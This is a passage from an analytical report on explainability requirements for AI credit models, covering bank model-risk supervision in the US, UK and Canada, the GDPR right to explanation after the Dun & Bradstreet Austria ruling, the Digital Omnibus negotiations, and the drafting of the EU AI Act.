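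IEEE 7001 (2021), from a professional association of engineers, comes closest to setting a pass mark. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, accident investigators and expert witnesses. At the lower levels, users get documentation and training material. At higher levels, they can ask the system why it just did something and, higher still, what it would do in a different situation. An assessor can therefore find that a system has failed to reach a given level. But those who specify the system choose the level, and the levels describe what kind of explanation people can get more than how faithful it is.

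There are good reasons not to prescribe a single method. FinRegLab found that no tool was best at every regulatory task. Mestre and colleagues rated five methods for a bank's fraud-detection system. Extracted rules ranked first for compliance, SHAP for developers, and counterfactuals and similar past cases tied for first for users. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but they fit the different needs of the four people who wanted an explanation of the refused loan.

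Some practitioners want something like a minimum standard for explanations, which would not require everyone to use the same method. The practitioners Dhaini and colleagues interviewed asked for precise statements of what an explanation must do to comply with regulations. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) cautions that SHAP or LIME output alone does not establish that a lender has met its legal duties. FinRegLab noted that the CFPB's 2022 circular set no threshold for accuracy, and suggested that regulators start by defining the qualities a trustworthy tool should have.

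More modestly, Shanklin and colleagues propose publishing the choices behind a test of faithfulness and the reasons for them. For example, a lender might state that it always compares refused applicants with people it only just approved. An examiner could then check whether the lender had used the same comparison for everyone or had switched when the answer was inconvenient.

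## Bank supervisors and models that cannot be fully explained

A bank examiner, unlike a rejected applicant, can demand a model's documentation and question the people who built it. Examiners use this access to check model risk management, the rules and routines by which banks validate, document and monitor their models. The aim is to stop a bank from losing money or breaking the law because a model is wrong or is used for a purpose it does not suit. Supervisors designed these routines around models that specialists could interpret. Much of the guidance does not mention explainability, but a bank would struggle to follow it without knowing why its models produce their results.

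### What a bank must do with a model

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the main US guidance on bank models in 2011. Few other national authorities have an equivalent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States for the Financial Stability Institute, which the Bank for International Settlements runs for supervisors. The guidance from all five countries covers roughly the same stages.

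| Stage | What the bank does | Where explainability enters |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The board and senior managers oversee the use of models | Many supervisors expect them to understand the models well enough to challenge them |
| Development | Developers document the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations | They cannot write down logic they do not know |
| Validation | People who did not build the model test whether it is suitable and conceptually sound | They have to judge the model's reasoning as well as its results |
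| Use and monitoring | Staff track performance and question results that make no sense | They need some idea of what would make sense |
| Internal audit | Auditors check whether the bank's process works | Little, unless they also review the model itself |

Validation is the hardest stage for an opaque model. A validator can compare any model's predictions with what happened, such as whether 4 per cent of a group of borrowers defaulted when the model predicted 4 per cent. To judge whether the model is conceptually sound, she also has to know how it treats each input. In a scorecard, she would see at once if missed payments earned an applicant extra points. In a model with several hundred decision trees, missed payments might raise the estimated risk for most people but lower it for a few with an unusual mix of debts. She would find this only by testing the right combination, and the model's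 predictions could look accurate until a recession produced many more such borrowers.

### Where complex models fit badly

Banks rate their models by risk and examine the riskiest ones most closely. Complexity raises the rating, and Britain's guidance explicitly counts a lack of explainability as complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it "somewhat ironic" that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. Close scrutiny of such models is reasonable, but it does not help if nobody can reliably explain them. Tools such as SHAP and LIME help only partly, because their explanations can be unstable or inaccurate.

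Some guidance also requires banks to follow a set process when they change a model. This is easy to do when a team rebuilds a scorecard every two years. But a model that updates itself as new data arrive may change every day, and it is unclear which of those updates should trigger the process.

Supervisors disagree about how well a bank must understand a model it buys from an outside firm. The 2011 US guidance let a bank that could not see inside a vendor's model rely more on sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models. Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and considers a vendor's model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Read literally, that would rule out large language models, which even their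 developers do not fully understand.

Model risk guidance also contains little about customers. It mostly covers what the bank knows, so a bank could comply and still tell a refused applicant nothing. In the United States, a separate law entitles the applicant to reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the guidance should cover explanations and complaints too, partly because failures can damage a bank's reputation.

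### Accepting less explanation for better performance

Their main proposal is to demand more explanation where a mistake would do more harm. A tool that summarises internal documents would need less explanation than a model that decides on loans. For critical decisions, supervisors could require either a readable model or explanation tools that are informative enough, probably more than one. Developers who chose a complex model would have to show how much better it performed than a simpler one.

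They would also let banks use some models that fall short of the explainability standard. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and the shortfall would have to be limited. The bank would also need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. If a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

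This proposal takes into account that banning an accurate model also has drawbacks. But it depends on a trade-off that Rudin disputes, and Canada's banking supervisor suggested in a 2023 report with the Global Risk Institute that complex models may not always predict better. The word "significantly" also needs a numerical threshold. Davis and colleagues' neural network beat simple rules by only a few percentage points, and two supervisors could reasonably disagree about whether that justified a waiver.

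Another difficulty is that banks measure performance on past data. A model that has learned a misleading pattern can outperform simpler models for years, but the pattern may fail when conditions change. Circuit breakers would limit the losses only if someone had guessed in advance which conditions should trigger them.

Models that calculate a bank's capital raise a different problem, because the bank benefits from a low estimate of risk. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses. Riskier loans require more of it, and supervisors allow some banks to estimate the risk with their own models. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" that a bank's own staff did not understand well would not inspire confidence. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has nevertheless used machine learning to calculate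 its capital for credit risk.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex capital models only for certain types of risk, or subjecting them to a stricter output floor. An output floor stops the capital requirement from falling below a fixed share of what the standard formula would give, which Basel III sets at 72.5 per cent. If the standard formula gave €100 million and the bank's model gave €60 million, the bank would need €72.5 million, or €90 million under a stricter floor of 90 per cent.

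The floor limits the damage from an error in the model even if nobody can find the error. It also removes much of the bank's reward for building a better model, and it does not help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

### What firms told regulators in 2021 and 2022

Regulators had asked the industry about these problems several years earlier. In March 2021, five US agencies, including the CFPB, published the *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which asked how banks used AI and how they governed it. The agencies extended the deadline from 1 June to 1 July because commenters had said the subject was technically complex, according to Reg Report's *Financial regulators push AI comments deadline to July 1* (2021).

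Risk.net's *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported concern among some banks that the questions could lead to rules that stifled new approaches to credit decisions and stress tests. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which is now challenging the CFPB's 2026 lending rule in court, wanted regulators to go further. It argued in 2021 that model risk should include discriminatory outcomes for consumers, not just losses for the bank. The agencies did not follow their questions with a general rule on AI.

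The Bank of England and the FCA published a discussion paper in October 2022 and took comments until February 2023. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) summarises the 54 responses, of which almost a quarter came from industry bodies and a fifth from banks.

Most respondents opposed a legal definition of AI for financial services because they expected it to go out of date quickly and to be either too broad or too narrow. The case against a definition is stronger in banking than elsewhere, because a bank supervisor already has authority over the whole bank, including all the software it uses, whether or not that software counts as AI. A legislature that wants to impose duties on AI has to define it first.

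Most respondents also saw no need for a new senior-manager duty covering AI, because they thought firms' existing governance and Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime were sufficient. Under the regime, a bank must name the person responsible for each important area, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A bank may use AI in lending, fraud detection and trading, each with its own head, and a single AI manager might give those heads an excuse to monitor AI less closely.

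Firms described regulation of AI as complex and fragmented, and wanted more guidance on outside suppliers' models. They thought the proposed British principles on model risk were sufficient for AI, but that some parts needed strengthening or clarifying. Linklaters' *UK regulators sum up industry views on AI in financial services* treated the responses as a guide to where the industry wanted more help. The firms therefore wanted help with method but resisted new requirements.

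The summary does not identify the dissenters. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes feedback statement on artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023) notes that the regulators anonymised the responses and made no policy proposals. The regulators reported no significant divergence between sectors, but this is weak evidence that customers would have agreed, because so many of the responses came from the industry.

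### Canada's deadline

Canada chose more detailed guidance. Its banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final *Guideline E-23* (2025) on 11 September 2025. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) explains that the guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions and all their models, whether built or bought. That scope is much broader than that of guidance that concentrates on capital models.

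The draft of OSFI's *Guideline E-23* proposed a start date of July 2025, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing Financial Risk Management*. In the letter accompanying the final guideline, OSFI said institutions had asked for three years to prepare. It gave them until 1 May 2027, about 20 months after publication. Institutions had also asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some for each stage of a model's life. Firms in both Britain and Canada wanted to know what would count as compliance, but the Canadian firms were given a deadline.

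### American guidance that banks may ignore

The United States moved the other way on 17 April 2026, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes validation, monitoring and governance, but states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

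The new guidance covers conventional machine learning, including models that score loan applicants, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can act on their own). The agencies said both were too new and fast-changing to include, and planned to ask the public about them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concluded that bankers would have to sort out many of the problems themselves.

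The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The handbook covered whether a model's level of explainability suited its use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited it as an example for other supervisors seven months before the withdrawal.

The agencies still considered explainability a problem. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC risk report from that spring, which listed "lack of explainability" and difficulties with validation among the challenges of advanced AI. By June, examiners were questioning banks about their use of AI but were not yet prescriptive, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, *Banking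 Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were stepping up their efforts again.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance had left out. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence" in the framework, following an executive order. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to focus more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

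A bank may consider explainability as one of several factors when it rates a system's risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC acknowledges that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law, but its framework creates no enforceable standards. An examiner can therefore ask about explainability but cannot fault a bank merely for departing from the framework.

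### Britain's regulators and Parliament

British regulators kept to the position most firms had supported. In April 2024, they published plans for a principles-based approach. Hogan Lovells concluded in *UK* that firms were unlikely to face prescriptive AI rules in the foreseeable future.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked for stress tests for AI-related shocks, and for guidance from the FCA by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they answer for. It did not ask for an AI statute. The committee thus accepted the industry's view that existing law could cover AI, but did not accept that firms already knew what that law required.

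### What practitioners say

Between April and November 2025, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people who worked with AI in finance (*Trade-offs in Financial AI*, 2025). They asked participants to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain their ranking. Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions any system had to meet. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would use the system.

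One participant, who certifies AI systems, said a financial firm "would just not get the approval" for a system without explainability. Two people at the same bank said European authorities did not allow black-box models in decision-making. Intesa Sanpaolo's use of machine learning suggests that the authorities' position is less absolute, but a bank that believes these models are banned will still avoid them.

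Other participants described much weaker pressure. An executive at an AI vendor, speaking about the slow uptake of automated decisions in Asia, said the regime there was "still weak" and that regulators rarely asked him how models worked. At one Asian bank, a credit model using unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to an app, helped expand the credit card base by 40 per cent. Its developer showed SHAP charts to the business team, who could not understand them because they were used to regression coefficients, so he had to describe how each factor affected the score.

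Some firms now use language models for this translation. That may make an explanation easier to read, but it could also mislead validators even if managers are satisfied with it. One participant warned that the text might have little to do with the actual input, and said staff had to keep checking it by hand.

The sample is small and mostly European, and the researchers recruited partly through their own project's network. Four participants worked for the same bank and five for AI vendors, and none worked for an outside supervisor. Evite and colleagues sensibly avoid drawing statistics from the rankings. The interviews are better evidence of how explanations fail inside firms than of how often they fail.

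### Are existing rules enough?

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. He is right that a bank remains responsible for a model even if another firm built it, so supervisors avoid much of the argument between developers and deployers that divided the NTIA's commenters. He is also right that supervisors can inspect the bank without waiting for an injured customer to sue.

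Those powers work only if examiners know what to ask and can act on the answers. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions for AI examinations, along with documents to request and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Acting on the answers may have become harder. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to drop recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, saying they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). State attorneys general have also asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

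The claim that existing rules suffice is weakest on how banks are supposed to comply. A bank can be fully responsible for a vendor's model and still lack the information to validate it. Reminding the bank that it is responsible does not give it that information. Supervisors could instead require vendors to open their models to banks, or forbid banks to buy models they cannot test. Existing rules also do not settle how good an explanation must be, which is probably why Canadian firms asked for more guidance on explainability.

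Human review is the usual substitute when a bank cannot explain a model well enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues include it among their safeguards, and the OCC's framework describes two versions: a person approves each output before the bank uses it, or monitors the system and can intervene in practice. But in May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, doubted the value of such review and thought retaining overall accountability was more important.

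Their doubts are well founded for the loan model. A loan officer with hundreds of unexplained refusals to review each day would probably rubber-stamp them, which is the risk Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned about. Holding a senior manager responsible for the results gives the bank a reason to test the model properly or choose a simpler one, but the manager still has no way to find out why the model refused a particular applicant.

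## The right to an explanation in European data protection law

When an automated system refuses someone credit in the European Union, they can seek an explanation under data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers most uses of information about identifiable people, so its rules on automated decisions apply well beyond banking. For years, scholars disagreed about whether those rules included a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the EU decided that they did.

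### The disputed texts

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

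Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them and how it uses that data. Under paragraph 1(h), the organisation must disclose any automated decision-making that Article 22 covers. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for the person. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that organisations must provide without being asked.

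The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, one of the numbered statements that come before its articles. The recital says that safeguards for automated decisions should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

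### The academic dispute

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They expected this to be hard for industry but saw an opportunity for computer scientists to design explainable algorithms.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that people had no binding right to learn why a system reached a particular decision, as opposed to how it worked in general. The European Parliament had wanted to put a right to an explanation in the article on automated decisions, but the final text mentioned it only in a non-binding recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply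 when an organisation obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 repeats their wording, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future. Wachter and her co-authors therefore concluded that even someone who asked after a decision could learn only how the system worked in general. They also suggested ways to strengthen the law.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that Article 15 contained a right to explanation, whether or not it used the phrase. They based their reading on the word "meaningful", arguing that the information has to mean something to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and should at least help her exercise her other rights, such as contesting the decision.

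Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining a system was so different from explaining a decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, an applicant who knows how it works and what data it used about her can work out why she was refused. This argument is convincing for a scorecard, but less so for a model made up of several hundred decision trees, where a general description would probably leave out the combination of factors that decided her case.

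If Wachter and her co-authors were right, a lender could comply by sending every applicant the same leaflet, whereas Selbst and Powles's reading required it to tell each rejected applicant something that helped her challenge the refusal.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell then proposed a way around the dispute in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Even though the law's requirements were still unsettled, companies could give people counterfactuals to help them understand a decision, contest it or do better next time. Counterfactuals would also reveal little about the model, which made them easier for companies to accept.

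### Credit scores as decisions

Credit agencies also argued that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, made this argument after a lender refused a woman a loan. It told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made the decision, the agency would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because lenders generally do not know how agencies calculate scores.

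The SCHUFA ruling therefore put the duty on the company that knows the model, whereas US credit law puts it on the lender. But the Court did not decide how much information people could demand about the logic of the decision, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

### The €10 contract

The Austrian case began when a mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by a credit assessment company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found that she was not creditworthy enough for payments of €10 a month.

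CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

In October 2019, the Austrian court found that this did not enable CK to understand her score. It ruled that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h), or at least had not given sufficient reasons why it could not comply. The decision became final, but the company gave her no further information. CK asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the company comply. The city refused because it thought the company had already done enough, so CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

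That court had to decide what information the company was required to give her, and it appointed an expert to advise it. It found clear signs that the information CK had received was wrong. According to that information, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her for poor credit standing. The Vienna court doubted that a right to information was of much use if a company could supply false information and nobody could check it.

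It sent its questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022. The Court suspended the case until it had decided the SCHUFA case, then ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in the Federal Administrative Court.

### What the company must explain

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The distinction that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi drew between these two kinds of explanation therefore no longer limits the right.

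The Court started with the wording, which varies between the EU's languages. For example, the Dutch version refers to "useful" information and the Romanian to "relevant" information, while the Spanish emphasises the information's importance. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. It then considered the GDPR's general rule that organisations must communicate concisely, intelligibly and in plain language. Finally, it considered the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest automated decisions, because they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

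This reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles. The Court also used recital 71, but only to interpret Article 15, which is binding. Wachter and her co-authors were therefore right that the recital was not enough by itself, but the Court rejected their narrow reading of Article 15.

A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but it must explain the decision even if the model is complicated. The CFPB told American lenders in 2022 that they must also explain decisions made with complicated models.

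The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used", which is not in the corresponding paragraph of the provisional English judgment. The difference probably matters little, because a company could hardly explain the procedure it applied without describing how it used her data.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term.

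But the Court said only that the Vienna court could accept counterfactuals. It did not require them or specify which data to vary, so the company could choose the most flattering change to mention.

The Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to receive much more. The table compares the expert's list with the judgment.

| What the expert wanted CK to receive | Position after the judgment |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | The company must tell her which data it used |
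| The mathematical formula | Insufficient by itself, and the company need not necessarily disclose it in full |
| The value she received for each factor | For the Vienna court to decide |
| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | For the Vienna court to decide, though an account of how other data would have changed her result might cover some of this |
| A list of scores from the six months before and after hers, which the company calculated with the same rule | If the list contains other people's protected data, an authority or court decides how much she may see |

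The expert wanted someone to be able to verify an explanation, which a formula and a list of comparable scores would help them do, whereas the Court wanted CK to be able to understand it.

The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation has to be faithful as well as clear. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must get enough information to check that the decision rested on the reasons she received. The Court of Justice replied only that another part of Article 15 lets her check whether her personal data are correct, that she could obtain the credit profile the operator had used, and that the company had to explain why this profile differed from the "equal weighting" result. So although CK has a right to a true explanation, she has no clear right to the evidence she would need to test it herself.

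### Explanation and trade secrets

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can meet all of these conditions. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but this should not lead a company to refuse all information. Austrian law went further and generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret.

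The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

This makes the company more accountable, because it no longer judges its own claim to secrecy and an outside body sees the evidence even if the applicant does not. That body can also check whether the company's explanation matches its model, which CK could not do. Staff of data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy, so a company cannot easily argue that disclosure to them would destroy the secret.

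But the Court gave no detailed criteria for weighing the interests, so authorities in two countries could decide similar cases differently. The procedure is also slow and starts only if someone complains. Few people would spend years in court over a phone contract, and a company that expects no complaint has little reason to submit its formula to anyone.

Counterfactuals make the conflict easier to manage because they can explain a decision while revealing very little about the formula. For example, a company can tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had lived at a different address.

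### When a company lacks the evidence

The SCHUFA ruling puts the duty to explain a score on the agency, but the agency may not have all the information about the refusal. In a case like CK's, the agency knows how it calculated the score, while the operator knows what score it required and whether it considered anything else. The agency can tell CK which changes would have raised her score, but it cannot tell her which would have got her the contract unless it knows what score the operator required.

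The agency probably has to explain only how it produced the score, because the Court described the result to be explained as one "such as a credit profile". The operator may also owe CK an explanation if it made its own decision automatically, but it cannot explain the agency's model, which it has never seen. She might have to ask both companies and combine their answers, and the judgment does not require them to cooperate.

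The evidence needed for an explanation may also no longer exist. An agency that regularly updates its model can reliably explain an old score only if it kept the earlier version and the data it used. CK's dispute was already in court in 2019, so the list of comparable scores that the expert wanted would now be many years old. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than necessary, so an agency might have lawfully deleted such records. The judgment requires the company to explain what it actually did but does not specify which records it must keep to do so.

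Some refusals fall outside these rules. If a loan officer genuinely considers an application and the score is only one of several factors, the decision may not count as solely automated, and the lender may not draw strongly enough on the score for the SCHUFA ruling to apply. The Court set no percentage for "strongly". US credit law also covers refusals by a loan officer and requires lenders to at least tell applicants that they can ask for reasons, whereas a European applicant has to know about Article 15 before she can use it.

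The judgment settled much of the central legal dispute by holding that people have a right to an explanation of their own result, and that companies cannot defeat this right merely by citing a complex model or a trade secret. But it left the method to companies, authorities and national courts. It did not settle whether a SHAP feature attribution would be enough, how accurate an explanation must be, or how an applicant could tell that an explanation was wrong.

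### Enforcement and guidance

Data protection authorities can penalise companies that do not explain their decisions. In September 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's automated system had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company had not adequately explained the refusals when they asked. As with American refusal letters, it is easier to prove that an explanation is missing than that it is wrong.

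In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities jointly adopted the guidance that the Court cited. They told companies to find simple ways to explain the rationale or criteria behind a decision, and to include "real, tangible examples". This advice is useful for presenting an explanation, but it does not help a company choose between SHAP and a counterfactual. Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains a separate right to explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk systems.

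SCHUFA has since developed a simpler score with 12 criteria, and consumers can add up the points themselves. This is much closer to the readable models that Rudin favours, and an agency that uses such a score can meet the Court's standard without a post-hoc tool. It is unclear how much the court rulings influenced the change.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, nine months after the judgment, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The Commission estimated that the changes would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A companion law on AI passed in July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

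The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition that had limited exceptions. The conditions would stay much the same, but a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

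The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were sympathetic, and EDRi noted in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that their first draft appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22.

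The next draft kept the prohibition but moved the Commission's idea about contracts to a recital. In *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April working document, the Council's presidency explained that automation could count as necessary for a contract even if it was not the only way to reach the decision. One of the most disputed points about automated decisions would again be in a recital. Lenders would find it easier to justify full automation, while critics could argue that a recital cannot weaken the article it accompanies.

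Either version would probably leave the right to an explanation largely intact. The Commission did not propose to rewrite Article 15(1)(h), which provides that right for the automated decisions that Article 22 permits. If more companies fully automated their decisions, more people might even be entitled to an explanation.

A proposed change to access requests, through which people obtain the explanation, could matter more. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse or charge for requests they consider abusive. Its draft treated a request made for purposes other than data protection as a possible sign of abuse. The European Data Protection Board's *Digital Omnibus*, a statement by the EU's data protection authorities, supported clearer rules on abuse but rejected that criterion. The Council's April document refers to "abusive intention" instead.

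Someone like CK could answer that she wants to contest an automated decision, which the GDPR gives her the right to do. Workers who need evidence for a pay dispute might have more difficulty. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also reports a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

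The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), though the German objections he reports concerned cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification. Civil society groups still considered the package a threat. In November, a broad coalition that included the French human rights league urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

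The Council and the European Parliament cannot begin talks until the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The Parliament first has to deal with more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, which the privacy group noyb analysed for its *Ranking* of the members who tabled them. Until a new law takes effect, companies have to follow Articles 15 and 22 as the Court of Justice has interpreted them.

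## The EU AI Act: from principle to technical standard

The EU's AI Act requires developers to build systems that can be explained. EU data protection law does not, though it gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Act turned a passage in a set of voluntary guidelines into legal duties and left a committee of standards experts to work out what many of those duties mean. The committee is late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties.

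### From guidelines to statute

The High-Level Expert Group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, after Thomas Metzinger's "red lines" had been removed. The guidelines state that when a system significantly affects people's lives, "it should be possible to demand a suitable explanation" of how it makes decisions, and that the explanation should suit the expertise of the person asking. The group also listed human oversight and accountability among its seven requirements, and accepted that making a system more explainable might make it less accurate.

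In a February 2020 White Paper, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed making several of these requirements compulsory for high-risk AI. It had concluded that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) summarises 1,215 responses to the plan. Of those who answered the question about legislation, 42 per cent wanted a new law, 33 per cent thought existing law might have gaps to fix, and 3 per cent considered existing law fully sufficient.

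A new law was favoured by 56 per cent of citizens and 46 per cent of civil society groups, but only 19 per cent of business respondents. Another 42 per cent of business respondents thought existing law might have gaps. Among small and medium-sized firms, 41 per cent wanted a new law, compared with only 11 per cent of large firms, which fits poorly with the argument that small firms have the most to fear from regulation.

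Between 83 and 91 per cent of respondents rated each of the White Paper's six requirements, which included information for users and human oversight, as important or very important. Respondents disagreed about scope and enforcement. About 55 per cent of businesses wanted to limit compulsory requirements to high-risk uses, compared with 39 per cent of citizens. Businesses also preferred to assess their own systems. The Act largely reflects what businesses wanted on both points, since its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and among the sensitive uses it lists, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

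The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required developers to inform the businesses that bought their systems, but it gave people no right to an explanation when those businesses made decisions about them. The European Parliament added that right in its June 2023 version, after lobbying by BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, notes that the right entered the Act "relatively quietly", while legislators were arguing about banned uses and generative AI.

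The right narrowed during the final negotiations. Parliament had wanted deployers to explain the "main parameters" of a decision and the related input data. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires them to explain only the "main elements of the decision taken".

### What Articles 13, 14 and 86 require

The Act calls the developer a "provider". It treats AI as high-risk when it is used in regulated products such as medical devices or for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include hiring and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, so the list covers the model that refused the borrower in the opening example.

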